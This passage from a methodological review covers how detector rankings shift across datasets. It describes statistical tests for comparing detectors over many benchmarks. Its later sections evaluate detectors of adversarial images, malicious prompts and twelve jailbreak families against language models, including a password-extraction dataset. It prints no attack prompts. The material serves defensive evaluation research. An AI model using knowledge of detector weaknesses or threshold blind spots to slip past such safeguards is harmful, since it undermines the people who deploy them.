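Changing only the color of an ink mark in an image can change how detectors rank. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested classifiers of skin lesions on images with ink marks on the skin. It compared red ink, which resembles a lesion, with green, purple and black ink. The next table gives the false positive rates of five of the feature-based detectors at a true positive rate of 80%. Lower rates are better.

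| Detector | Red ink | Other ink |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 24.1% | 56.7% |
| FeatureNorm | 34.9% | 77.9% |
| Local outlier factor | 36.2% | 65.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 52.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 54.2% | 63.6% |

FeatureNorm, which uses the size of the features, is second with red ink and last with the other colors. GRAM, which uses correlations between features at several layers, goes from fourth to first. Nearest neighbors would therefore rank first on a benchmark that happened to contain mostly red ink, and GRAM would rank first on one with mostly black ink.

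Artificial anomalies can introduce cues that real ones lack. Hendrycks and colleagues criticized Fishyscapes, a street-scene benchmark made by pasting foreign objects into photographs, because the pasted objects have the wrong lighting and orientation. A detector can find these objects from signs of editing, which would not help it find a real obstacle on a road.

### Averages over easy and hard sets

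Papers often average over OOD sets to get a single ranking, but the average depends on which sets are included. Over the five OOD sets in the CIFAR-100 table, with fixed settings, the means are 82.3% for Mahalanobis distance, 81.5% for ODIN and 80.4% for maximum softmax probability. Mahalanobis distance drops from first to last if the average includes only CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

An average over several out-of-distribution sets depends most on the sets with large gaps between detectors. SVHN is one of five sets, but it accounts for more than three-quarters of Mahalanobis distance's 1.9-point lead over maximum softmax probability. If the benchmark had used two more sets close to the training data instead of SVHN and LSUN, a different detector would probably have ranked first on the same networks.

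An average across datasets is still useful if its weights match the proportions of inputs that a system will receive. Those proportions are rarely known for OOD inputs, and equal weights are only a convention. Reporting the score for each dataset lets readers apply their own weights.

### Training and test prompts from the same sources

For all these reasons, a correct result on one dataset is a poor guide to results on another. Drawing training and test data from the same sources is a separate problem, because even a single detector's score then overestimates its performance on new data.

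Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the error for classifiers of malicious prompts. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained linear probes on the internal signals of four language models. Ordinary cross-validation pools the prompts, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every source then appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one and tests on the one left out. (For this test, Fomin merged two of the datasets, which left 17.)

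| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The fault also affects rankings. The Llama probe has the lowest AUROC in cross-validation, but it scores more than six points higher than both Qwen probes on datasets left out of training.

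A confidence interval doesn't account for this because it covers only the variation among prompts from the same sources. With about 50,000 prompts of each kind, Hanley and McNeil's formula puts the 95% interval around 0.996 at roughly ± 0.0004. The result on new datasets is about 200 times that far below 0.996. More prompts from the same sources would narrow the interval but wouldn't move it closer to that result.

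The leave-one-dataset-out result has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Fomin's DeLong interval for the Llama probe, 0.911 to 0.915, treats all the prompts as independent, but accuracy on single datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. Treating the 17 datasets as the independent units gives a t interval for mean accuracy of 80.6% ± 8.4 points, compared with about ± 0.5 points from sampling error in the prompts alone. The wider interval is approximate because the 17 classifiers share most of their training data.

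Datasets with only one kind of prompt make cross-validation more misleading. Six of the 17 datasets are wholly malicious and five wholly benign, so recognizing that a prompt comes from one of these is enough to label it. For example, a business email from the Enron collection is always benign in this benchmark, whatever it asks for. Based on the published sizes and proportions, giving every prompt the more common label in its source dataset would be right about 90% of the time, but this rule would be useless on a new source. Sources are also easy to recognize, since a classifier that Fomin trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right for 96.6% of prompts.

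One-sided datasets explain only part of the gap in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets. In one of these, jayavibhav, half the prompts are malicious, so knowing the source doesn't help predict the label. Yet accuracy fell from 94.5% on its official test set to 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training. The probe must have learned differences between that dataset's malicious and benign prompts that it couldn't learn from other sources.

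It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from such shortcuts. Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on the dataset, but removing them changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard remedies closed almost none of the gap. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of some kind of attack, which makes the task harder even for a detector that uses no shortcuts. Either way, 0.912 is the better estimate of performance on prompts from a new source, and 0.996 applies only if future prompts come from the original sources.

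Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't produce a stable ranking by itself. Fomin compared a probe on the raw signals with one on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites those signals as a long list of mostly inactive features. On Llama, the raw probe was 81.8% accurate and the autoencoder probe 74.5%. On Gemma the order reversed, with the raw probe at 68.3% and the autoencoder probe at 76.2%. Even on Llama, the raw probe was less accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. More than two-thirds of its average lead came from BIPIA, the largest dataset, where it was 37 points better.

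David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a similar cancellation when they added a short instruction after each user message before reading the probe. An instruction to read the message carefully lowered Llama's mean AUROC over nine datasets by only 0.4 points, even though AUROC on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, fell from 83% to 63%. The other eight datasets must therefore have gained an average of about two points.

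A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own, because there are no benign prompts to compare them with. David and Fomin ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts. This gave a separate AUROC for each of the nine datasets with malicious prompts, although only four of them also had benign prompts.

### Are the reversals predictable?

More optimistically, rankings may be predictable from measurable properties of the trained network. If so, much of the variation described here follows a pattern that researchers have not yet modeled, and treating it as random would discard useful information. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also examines how detection depends on the network's representation.

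The ReAct results support this view, because the detector got worse as newer recipes removed the activations it relies on. Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors based on distances or on correlations between features were usually steadier across recipes. They found the same division in four vision transformers, a different kind of network. They recommend the top detectors from standard benchmarks for conventionally trained networks, and nearest neighbors, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis distance for networks trained with heavier augmentation or regularization.

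Simple properties of a network predict much less. Across the 56 networks, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.04 with classification accuracy and −0.17 with calibration error. The more promising measurements, such as the sparsity of the features, come from only four of the ResNets, and the researchers used them to explain results they already had. A stronger test would be to predict the order of detectors on new networks before scoring them. The existing evidence also distinguishes only broad groups of detectors, and is unlikely to reliably rank two similar ones half a point apart.

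Measuring the network is not enough to predict which detector will win. In the toy example, the winner depends on where the OOD points lie, and moving them reverses the ranking even though the classifier and its training data stay the same. A user can measure a network before deploying it, but usually has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

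## Statistical tests across many datasets and many detectors

Detector rankings reverse from one dataset to another, so a claim that one detector is better in general needs a test that accounts for those reversals. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) sets out the usual procedure, which is to rank the methods on each dataset and then test whether their average ranks differ by more than expected by chance.

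### Datasets as the sample

The sample size in this procedure is the number of datasets, which is usually well below 30. Demšar uses one score for each method on each dataset, and measures uncertainty from how the comparison varies between datasets. More test images or training runs make each score more reliable, but they don't increase the sample size because they don't show how a detector would do on another dataset.

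Demšar gives three reasons not to use a paired t-test on the per-dataset differences, although it would be simpler. First, the differences may not be comparable across datasets. A gain of 2 points removes two-thirds of the shortfall from a perfect score at an AUROC of 97%, but only a fifteenth of it at 70%. Second, with fewer than about 30 datasets, the test needs normally distributed differences, and there are too few datasets to check for normality. Third, one extreme dataset can dominate the average. Demšar makes an exception for closely related problems, such as databases on one disease from several institutions, where an average is meaningful.

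### The Friedman test by hand

Ranks avoid all three problems. Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on a CIFAR-100 classifier, keeping each detector's setting the same for every OOD set, and their results are few enough to work through. Each cell gives the rank, with the AUROC in brackets.

| OOD set | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 (78.1) | 1 (78.5) | 3 (75.3) |
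| STL-10 | 2 (79.4) | 1 (79.8) | 3 (77.6) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3 (81.2) | 2 (83.1) | 1 (83.7) |
| LSUN | 3 (82.7) | 2 (84.7) | 1 (86.9) |
| SVHN | 3 (80.7) | 2 (81.2) | 1 (88.1) |
| Mean rank | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

If $k$ detectors were equally good, each would have an expected mean rank of $(k+1)/2$, which is 2 here. The Friedman statistic adds up the squared departures from that value. With $N$ datasets and mean ranks $\bar R_j$,

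$$Q=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

For this table, $Q = 5\times(0.36+0.16+0.04) = 2.8$. Comparing $Q$ with a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom gives p = 0.25. But that approximation is poor for five datasets, and counting all 7,776 possible sets of rankings gives p = 0.37. Either way, these five datasets don't establish any difference between the three detectors.

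### Which pairs differ

A significant Friedman test shows only that the detectors are not all equal. Finding out which ones differ requires a test for each pair, and 21 detectors make 210 pairs. If all 21 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 10 false positives on average.

The Friedman test doesn't prevent this. If 20 detectors are equal and one is much worse, the test will correctly reject overall equality, and the 190 pairs among the equal detectors will still produce nine or ten false positives.

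The Nemenyi test sets one threshold for all pairs at once. Two detectors differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

$$\mathrm{CD}=q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ comes from the distribution of the range of $k$ normal variables. For five detectors at the 5% level, $q$ is 2.728, so on 10 datasets the critical difference is $2.728\times\sqrt{30/60}=1.93$ ranks. A detector with a mean rank of 1.5 would then differ significantly from one at 3.5, but not from one at 3.4.

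| Datasets | CD for 5 detectors | CD for 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.73 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 5.0 |

With 21 detectors and 10 datasets, the test can distinguish the top-ranked detectors from those in the bottom half, but it can't show which of the top-ranked detectors is best.

Holm's procedure corrects a list of ordinary p-values instead. It sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, describe more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs. Some of these use the fact that if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C. This makes some combinations of true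 and false equalities impossible, so the correction doesn't have to account for them.

A paper on one new detector can avoid most of the correction for multiple comparisons by comparing it only with the 20 older ones, which cuts the number of comparisons from 210 to 20. Demšar recommends this when the purpose of a study is to test a new method.

### Twenty-two OOD detectors

The fullest application of these tests to OOD detection is *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025, revised 2026). They compared 22 detectors on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes. The classifiers were VGG-13s trained from scratch in three ways and fine-tuned vision transformers, with five seeds for each. Their main score, AUGRC, is the probability that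 an input is a failure and the detector accepts it, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. For each classifier, they sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by distance in the feature space of CLIP, a separate image model.

The analysis ranks detectors within each block, which is a combination of dataset, training method, metric and run on which every detector has a score. The worked example ranks six detectors by how well they find the classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-10. It has 15 blocks, from three training methods with five runs each.

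| Detector | What it measures | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | entropy of the softmax probabilities | 1.67 |
| Confidence | a confidence score learned in training | 2.20 |
| Maximum softmax | largest probability | 3.07 |
| CTM | angle between the features and the nearest class's weights | 3.93 |
| fDBD | distance to the decision boundaries | 4.60 |
| Energy | smooth maximum of the logits | 5.53 |

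The Friedman statistic is 46.2, with p below $10^{-8}$. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then use Conover's test for each pair. Nemenyi's formula uses the variance that ranks would have if all the detectors were equal. Conover's uses the variance that remains around the observed mean ranks:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{2\left(\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2-N\sum_j \bar R_j^2\right)}{N(N-1)(k-1)},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the rank of detector $j$ in block $i$. When the blocks mostly agree, this variance is much smaller. In the example, two detectors differ significantly under Conover's test if their mean ranks are 0.874 apart, while Nemenyi's critical difference is 1.95. (The paper's appendix prints a simpler standard error, which would make the threshold 1.34 and put fDBD and energy in one group. The groups it reports match Conover's formula.)

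The last step groups detectors so that no two in the same group differ significantly. GEN and Confidence form the top group, and the paper's main figure shows the top group for each classifier and OOD group.

On the VGG-13s, energy and maximum logit are often in the top groups for near-OOD data. For far-OOD data, CTM, fDBD and a nearest-neighbor variant of the energy score replace them there. On the vision transformers, detectors that measure how badly a simplified model of the training features reconstructs an input do better on the mid and far sets.

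The number of detectors in a top group depends partly on which datasets are ranked together. Under OpenOOD's division into near and far datasets, the far top group for the CIFAR-100 vision transformer has eight detectors. When the OOD datasets are split into three groups instead, one detector leads on the mid datasets and two others lead on the far ones. Combining datasets on which different detectors win brings the mean ranks closer together, so many detectors can appear tied even when there are clear winners on each kind of data.

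### What Holm's correction changes

An earlier version of the paper described its pairwise tests as Holm-corrected, but the latest version uses unadjusted p-values and reports the corrected results alongside them. In the worked example, the correction changes one of the 15 decisions. The unadjusted p-value for Energy versus fDBD is about 0.037, and Holm's procedure multiplies it by five, so the difference is no longer significant.

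With 22 detectors there are 231 pairs, and the correction matters much more. Across 48 combinations of network type, training data and OOD group, it increases the average size of the top group from 2.8 detectors to 5.0. The corrected group always contains the uncorrected one, and the two are identical in only 14 cases. Mahalanobis distance on normalized features is in two top groups without the correction and eight with it.

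The pattern across OOD groups mostly holds after correction. On the VGG-13s, fDBD is in nine of the 12 corrected top groups for far-OOD data, while energy and maximum logit are in three. But CTM is in 10 of the 12 corrected top groups for near-OOD data, up from six, which weakens the contrast between near- and far-OOD results. Detectors in a published top group therefore belong there under either rule, but a detector's absence is not reliable evidence that it performs worse.

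### Predicting the leaders from a network's geometry

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested whether a network's geometry predicts which detectors will do well on it. They measured neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather around their average, and these averages spread out evenly and line up with the classifier's weights.

For each detector, they fitted a logistic model on the VGG-13s to predict from these measurements whether it belongs to the top group. They then applied the models unchanged to 56 ResNet-18s, without using any OOD data from those networks. This produced a shortlist of about eight detectors per network. The table gives the average regret, which is how far a choice fell short of the best detector, measured in AUGRC.

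| OOD group | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The paper emphasizes that regret falls by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the best single choice. But even a random shortlist of eight has an advantage over one detector. Compared with random shortlists, the geometry reduces regret by about 36% on near and mid sets and 65% on far sets. So the geometry helps predict which detectors will do well, which supports the view that some reversals between networks follow a pattern.

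The pattern doesn't extend to fine-tuned vision transformers or to 47 ImageNet models, where a random shortlist did about as well. A user with a shortlist still has to choose among eight detectors.

### Benchmark datasets are not independent

The Friedman test assumes independent blocks, which OOD benchmarks rarely provide. All five rows of the worked table share the same ID test images and the same three networks. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine classes and produce identical rankings. If a quirk of one network favors detector A on every OOD set, A can win ten rows out of ten and get a p-value of 0.002, even though the ten wins amount to one observation.

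The datasets in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's study overlap, as is typical of the field. Four classifiers, each tested on eight OOD sets, give 32 dataset pairs, but these pairs draw on only nine OOD collections, two of which are cropped and resized versions of the same LSUN photographs. Two of the classifiers were trained on the same images with different labels. For TinyImageNet, the far group contains only SVHN.

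Counting training runs as extra datasets makes the problem worse, because $Q$ is proportional to the number of blocks. Suppose each of Tajwar and colleagues' three networks had produced the rankings in the worked table, and a researcher entered them as 15 blocks. The mean ranks would stay the same, but $Q$ would triple to 8.4 and the approximate p-value would fall from 0.25 to 0.015.

Treating combinations of dataset and network as independent blocks can cause the same inflation. For the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues compared, Nemenyi's critical difference would be 1.5 ranks if all 448 combinations of network and OOD set were independent blocks, but 11 ranks if only the eight OOD sets were.

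Runs are legitimate blocks for a claim about retraining on fixed datasets, and that is the best reading of the 15 blocks in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's example. But runs of one training method also resemble one another. If the five runs of each method always gave the same ranks, there would effectively be three blocks, and the same mean ranks would give $Q=9.2$ and p of about 0.10.

To support a claim about new datasets, a researcher should first average over runs, then enter each dataset into the test once, merging near-duplicates. If the OOD sets share a classifier, treating each ID dataset as the unit of analysis is safer, but most benchmarks then have only three or four units, so all of these tests have little power.

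Benchmark datasets aren't a random sample, but the Friedman p-value is still meaningful. It is the probability that these datasets would agree at least this closely on the ranking of the detectors if every ranking were equally likely on each dataset. Extending the result to a hospital's scans or a factory's photographs requires a separate argument that they resemble the benchmark datasets.

### What mean ranks leave out

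Ranks discard the size of each lead. In the worked table, ODIN has the best mean rank, but Mahalanobis distance has the highest mean AUROC, 82.3% against 81.5%. Mahalanobis distance leads ODIN by 6.9 points on SVHN and by 0.6 on Tiny ImageNet, and the two leads count the same. Ranking keeps one unusual dataset from deciding the result, but it also lets a detector reach first place through leads too small to matter. Researchers should report the score differences next to the ranks.

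Mean ranks also depend on which other methods are in the table. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, argue against Nemenyi's test and its relatives for this reason. One of their examples resembles many detector papers. A researcher compares a new method with an old one and adds some weaker variants of the new method. Suppose there are three variants and 20 datasets, and the old and new methods each win on half of them:

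- On the ten datasets where the old method wins, it ranks first and the new one second.
- On the other ten, the new method ranks first, its variants take the next three places and the old method ranks fifth.

The new method's mean rank is 1.5 and the old one's is 3.0. This gap exceeds the critical difference of 1.36, so the new method is significantly better under Nemenyi's test, even though the two methods won equally often.

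Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, the sign test detected the difference between two methods 94% of the time on 20 datasets. When three much better methods were added, the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time, because the gap in mean ranks stayed the same while the assumed variance grew fivefold. Benavoli and colleagues found the same dependence in real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. The difference between one pair of classifiers was significant when the test included any of seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers, but not when it included any of the remaining three.

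A sound way to compare each pair of detectors is the Wilcoxon or sign test, corrected for the number of pairs, because these tests use only the two detectors' own scores. However, this requires more datasets than most detector papers have. With 21 detectors there are 210 pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.00024 (0.05/210). Neither test can reach that in its two-sided form with fewer than 14 datasets, even if one detector wins on all of them. Comparing one new detector with the 20 others requires at least ten datasets.

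### "Not distinguishable" is not a tie

In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's example, Confidence doesn't differ significantly from GEN or from maximum softmax probability, but GEN and maximum softmax probability do differ significantly from each other. This can happen because two small gaps may each be below the significance threshold while their sum is above it. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't mean equality, because if Confidence equaled both of the other detectors, they would equal each other.

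Sorting detectors into separate tiers therefore loses information. The example's final list puts GEN and Confidence in the first tier, CTM and maximum softmax in the second, and energy in the third. It does not show that Confidence and maximum softmax were indistinguishable, and it omits fDBD because that detector's only group overlapped with one already listed. A table of each detector's estimated difference from the leader, with intervals, avoids both problems. It also shows whether a detector is close to the leader or just poorly measured.

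### Bayesian and worst-case comparisons

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, argue that machine-learning researchers should abandon significance tests for Bayesian analysis. A hierarchical model suits comparisons over datasets well. Let $d_i$ be A's observed lead on dataset $i$, with standard error $s_i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the true lead:

$$d_i\sim N(\theta_i,s_i^2),\qquad \theta_i\sim N(\mu,\tau^2).$$

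Here $\mu$ is the average lead over all datasets of this kind, and $\tau$ is the spread of the lead across them. Fitting the model gives a probability distribution for the lead on an untested dataset, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

In the worked table, Mahalanobis distance's lead over maximum softmax probability is −2.8, −1.8, 2.5, 4.2 and 7.4 points. If the errors $s_i$ are negligible and the priors are flat (on $\mu$ and $\log\tau$), the average lead has an 81% chance of being positive. But Mahalanobis distance has only a 65% chance of scoring higher on the next dataset. It has a 57% chance of leading by more than a point, a 28% chance of trailing by more than a point, and a 15% chance of being within a point of maximum softmax probability.

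These probabilities are easier to act on than p = 0.37. The model can also include extra terms for shared networks or image sources, but these can only be estimated from the available data. With five datasets, the estimate of $\tau$ depends heavily on the prior, and the model assumes that the next dataset will resemble the previous ones.

Someone who needs to avoid bad failures may care more about a detector's worst dataset than its average. In the worked table, the lowest AUROC is 78.5% for ODIN, 78.1% for maximum softmax and 75.3% for Mahalanobis distance, which favors ODIN. The largest shortfall from the best detector on any dataset is 3.2 points for Mahalanobis distance, 6.9 for ODIN and 7.4 for maximum softmax, which favors Mahalanobis distance. The lowest AUROC mostly reflects how hard the hardest dataset is, while the shortfall measures how much AUROC is lost by not using the best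 detector for a dataset. Adding datasets to a benchmark can worsen either measure but never improve it, so both are comparable only between detectors tested on the same datasets.

### The inflated score of a winner

Picking the highest score from a long table also makes the winner look better than it is. If 21 equally good detectors have independent, normally distributed errors, the top scorer is expected to be about 1.9 standard errors above its true mean and nearly half a standard error ahead of the runner-up.

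In OpenOOD v1.5, the median standard deviation for near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 was 0.56 points over three runs, so the standard error is 0.32 and the inflation would be about 0.6 points. Testing every detector on the same networks reduces the inflation, because an error that raises all the scores equally doesn't affect which detector ranks first. If the errors of every pair of detectors have correlation $\rho$, the inflation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about 0.2 points.

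The inflation is largest when the real differences between detectors are small. If their true means are spread over many points, the detector with the highest score is usually the best one, and its score needs little correction. If the top few detectors are separated by only a few tenths of a point, chance may account for most of the winner's margin.

Holm's correction doesn't remove this bias, because it adjusts p-values but not scores. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one group of networks and datasets and score it on another. The second score has no selection bias, however many candidates were compared.

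## Comparing detectors of adversarial inputs

In OOD detection, researchers test the network from every training run on the same images. But they usually compute adversarial images against one particular network, by adding a small perturbation to an ordinary image that changes that network's prediction. They have to compute new perturbations when the network is retrained, so each training run has its own test set.

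Many evaluations also discard failed attacks, which changes the test set again. Suppose an attack fools network 1 on every image, but fools network 2 only on the more fragile half. On both networks, the detector catches 60% of successful attacks on fragile images and 90% of those on other images. Its overall catch rate is then 75% on network 1 and 60% on network 2, although it is equally good at catching attacks on fragile images in both cases. Network 2 is still the safer system, because 20% of all attempts fool the classifier and escape the detector, compared with 25% on network 1.

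Counting all attempts avoids this problem. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of attacked images that the whole system handles correctly, either because the classifier is still right or because the detector flags the image. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the paper's detector flagged 90.5% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the system handled 96.1% correctly.

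### Pairing and the spread over runs

Pairing still works for post-hoc detectors, because two detectors on the same network receive the same adversarial images. It fails when each detector has its own classifier. Even if the attacks on both classifiers start from the same source images, the perturbed images differ, and so does the set of images on which the attack succeeds. A researcher can keep only the source images on which the attack fooled both classifiers, but the result then applies only to such images.

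A standard deviation over runs also means something different for adversarial inputs, because only the source images stay the same from run to run. It reflects differences in how well the attack works on each network, which attacks succeed, and the attack's random choices, as well as any differences in the detector.

The alternative is to compute one set of attacks and use it on every network. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both approaches on ten networks that classify particle collisions and differ only in their seeds. Attacks regenerated for each network changed its prediction on 89% of events on average. Attacks pooled from all ten runs changed predictions on about 70% of events. The pool includes each network's own attacks, so the rate for attacks from other networks alone is probably about 68%.

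Using the same adversarial inputs for every network makes runs comparable but weakens the attack, because some inputs made to fool one network don't fool another. Keeping those inputs tests the detector partly on harmless inputs, and dropping them gives each run a different test set again. Attacks regenerated for each network suit a claim about attackers who have access to it, while attacks transferred from another network suit a claim about attackers who don't. With ten networks, a researcher can cover both cases by generating a set of attacks against each network and scoring every network on all ten sets, which requires no extra training.

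The attack's randomness seems to matter less. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) repeated an attack with three seeds on eleven fixed classifiers. The standard deviation of accuracy under attack was at most 1.2 points for each classifier. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) regenerated fake videos with three seeds for each of four video generators. For each generator, the mean AUROC of seven detectors varied by at most 1.05 points, and the differences between generators persisted. Neither experiment retrained the networks, so these figures exclude variation from training.

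### Catching every attack or the average attack

When researchers test detectors with several attacks on the same image, the way they combine the results can affect which detector ranks first. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, attack each image in several ways and discard the attempts that don't fool the classifier. They credit a detector for an image only if it flags every remaining version. Each unperturbed image counts once, as usual.

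They tested five detectors on one CIFAR-10 network, using attacks with four different mathematical objectives. The table compares each detector's average AUROC over the four objectives, calculated from their published results, with its AUROC under the MEAD rule. Both columns average over the same four groups of attacks, which differ in how they limit the perturbation.

| Detector | What it uses | Average over objectives | MEAD |
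|---|---|---|---|
| LID | how crowded the space around the features is | 78.8% | 64.0% |
| Feature squeezing | change in prediction when the image is simplified | 76.5% | 66.4% |
| NSS | statistical regularities of natural photographs | 74.8% | 71.8% |
| KD-BU | density of the features, and model uncertainty | 67.9% | 53.0% |
| MagNet | error in reconstructing the image | 65.2% | 64.6% |

LID drops from first to fourth, and NSS rises from third to first. The results for one group of attacks help explain this. For these attacks, LID's AUROC is 88.9% on one objective and about 69% on the other three. Feature squeezing scores 73.5% on that same objective and about 93% on the others, while NSS stays between 67.1% and 67.8% on all four. Strong results on some objectives raise a detector's average, but under MEAD a strong result on three objectives doesn't make up for a miss on the fourth.

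The MEAD score also depends on whether a detector misses the same images across attacks. Suppose detector A catches 90% of each of two attacks but misses different images in each, while detector B catches 85% of each and misses the same images in both. A's average is five points higher, but its MEAD score is 80%, compared with 85% for B.

A longer list of attacks gives a detector more chances to miss, so MEAD scores are comparable only between detectors tested on the same list. The list also affects which images count. If one attack fails on an image and three others succeed, the image is excluded from the first attack's test set but still counts under MEAD. Granese and colleagues note that this can make a detector's MEAD score higher than its score on a single objective.

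Other papers use "worst case" for a less strict measure. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) tested a text detector against four attacks, which evaded it 12.1%, 15.2%, 15.0% and 19.7% of the time. The paper reports the highest rate, 19.7%, as the worst case, and the average is 15.5%. If all four attacks targeted the same texts, the share of texts that evaded the detector at least once could be anywhere from 19.7% to 61.9%. The average describes an attacker who picks a method at random, and the paper's figure describes one who always uses the best single method. MEAD's rule describes an attacker who tries every method on each input and succeeds if any version evades the detector.

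Granese and colleagues used one trained classifier per dataset and report no uncertainty for their scores. The MEAD scores of feature squeezing, MagNet and LID are within 2.4 points of one another, and their order could easily change if the classifier were retrained.

### Attacks that the detector has already seen

Many detectors learn from examples of attacks, so their ranking depends on whether the test repeats the attack used in training. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, combined three detectors into one, ENAD, and compared it with its components on two network designs, three datasets and several attacks. When they fitted and tested the detectors on the same attack, ENAD had the highest AUROC in all 18 settings that involved three of the attacks. When they instead fitted every detector on a fourth attack and tested the same 18 settings, ENAD led in only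 seven, and one of its component detectors led in nine.

In the most extreme case, ENAD's AUROC fell from 99.5% to 60.3%, while Mahalanobis distance's fell from 99.1% to 98.1%. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which trains one detector on a mixture of all the attacks it tests, acknowledges that its results don't establish that the detector works on attacks in general.

### Five runs on one classifier

Yun and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of five runs for most detectors in their main tables. Their own detector combines two scores based on how an image's representation changes from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 99.85 ± 0.005% for one attack and 95.95 ± 0.102% for another.

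The classifier stayed the same throughout, so the ± can include variation from refitting the detector's own small networks, and perhaps from randomness in the attack, but not from retraining the classifier. When the classifier was retrained, the scores of Szyc and colleagues' OOD detectors on house numbers had standard deviations of about 1 to 15 points. Adversarial detectors may behave differently, but a spread of 0.005 points on a single ResNet-110 is no evidence that they do, since it supports a claim only about that classifier.

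### Twelve families of jailbreaks

Malicious prompts are easier to keep the same across models than adversarial images, because every model can be given the same text. But some attacks produce different prompts for each model. In the collection that Tehabsim and colleagues used, one attack family has 500 prompts for each of three models but only 42 for Llama-2. The standard error of the detection rate for that family is 7.6 percentage points on Llama-2 and 1.0 on Llama-3.

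One study tested four detectors on four language models with twelve jailbreak families. One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious, and checks for an unusual pattern of similarities across the model's layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, sets the detector's threshold at a quantile of the scores of benign prompts. A 5% target for the false positive rate therefore holds only if later benign prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

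Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms. They then measured the false-alarm rate on 500 prompts that real users had typed.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
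| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could plausibly push the true rate up to about 9%. Twelve of the 16 rates are higher than that. A control experiment with MTK set the threshold on equally small sets of real-user prompts and produced fewer false alarms, so the high rates were due to the kind of prompt rather than the number.

Moving the threshold to restore the 5% rate also changed which detector looked best. On Llama-2 with the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on average over the twelve families, the linear probe 95.4% and GradSafe 77.5%. With a threshold from real-user prompts, the figures were 57.0%, 70.5% and 69.7%. MTK's early lead came with a false-alarm rate three times GradSafe's. (Tehabsim and colleagues caution against treating their results as a general ranking, because they had to adapt some detectors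 to models that the original code didn't cover.)

### Fifty seeds and the seed in the release

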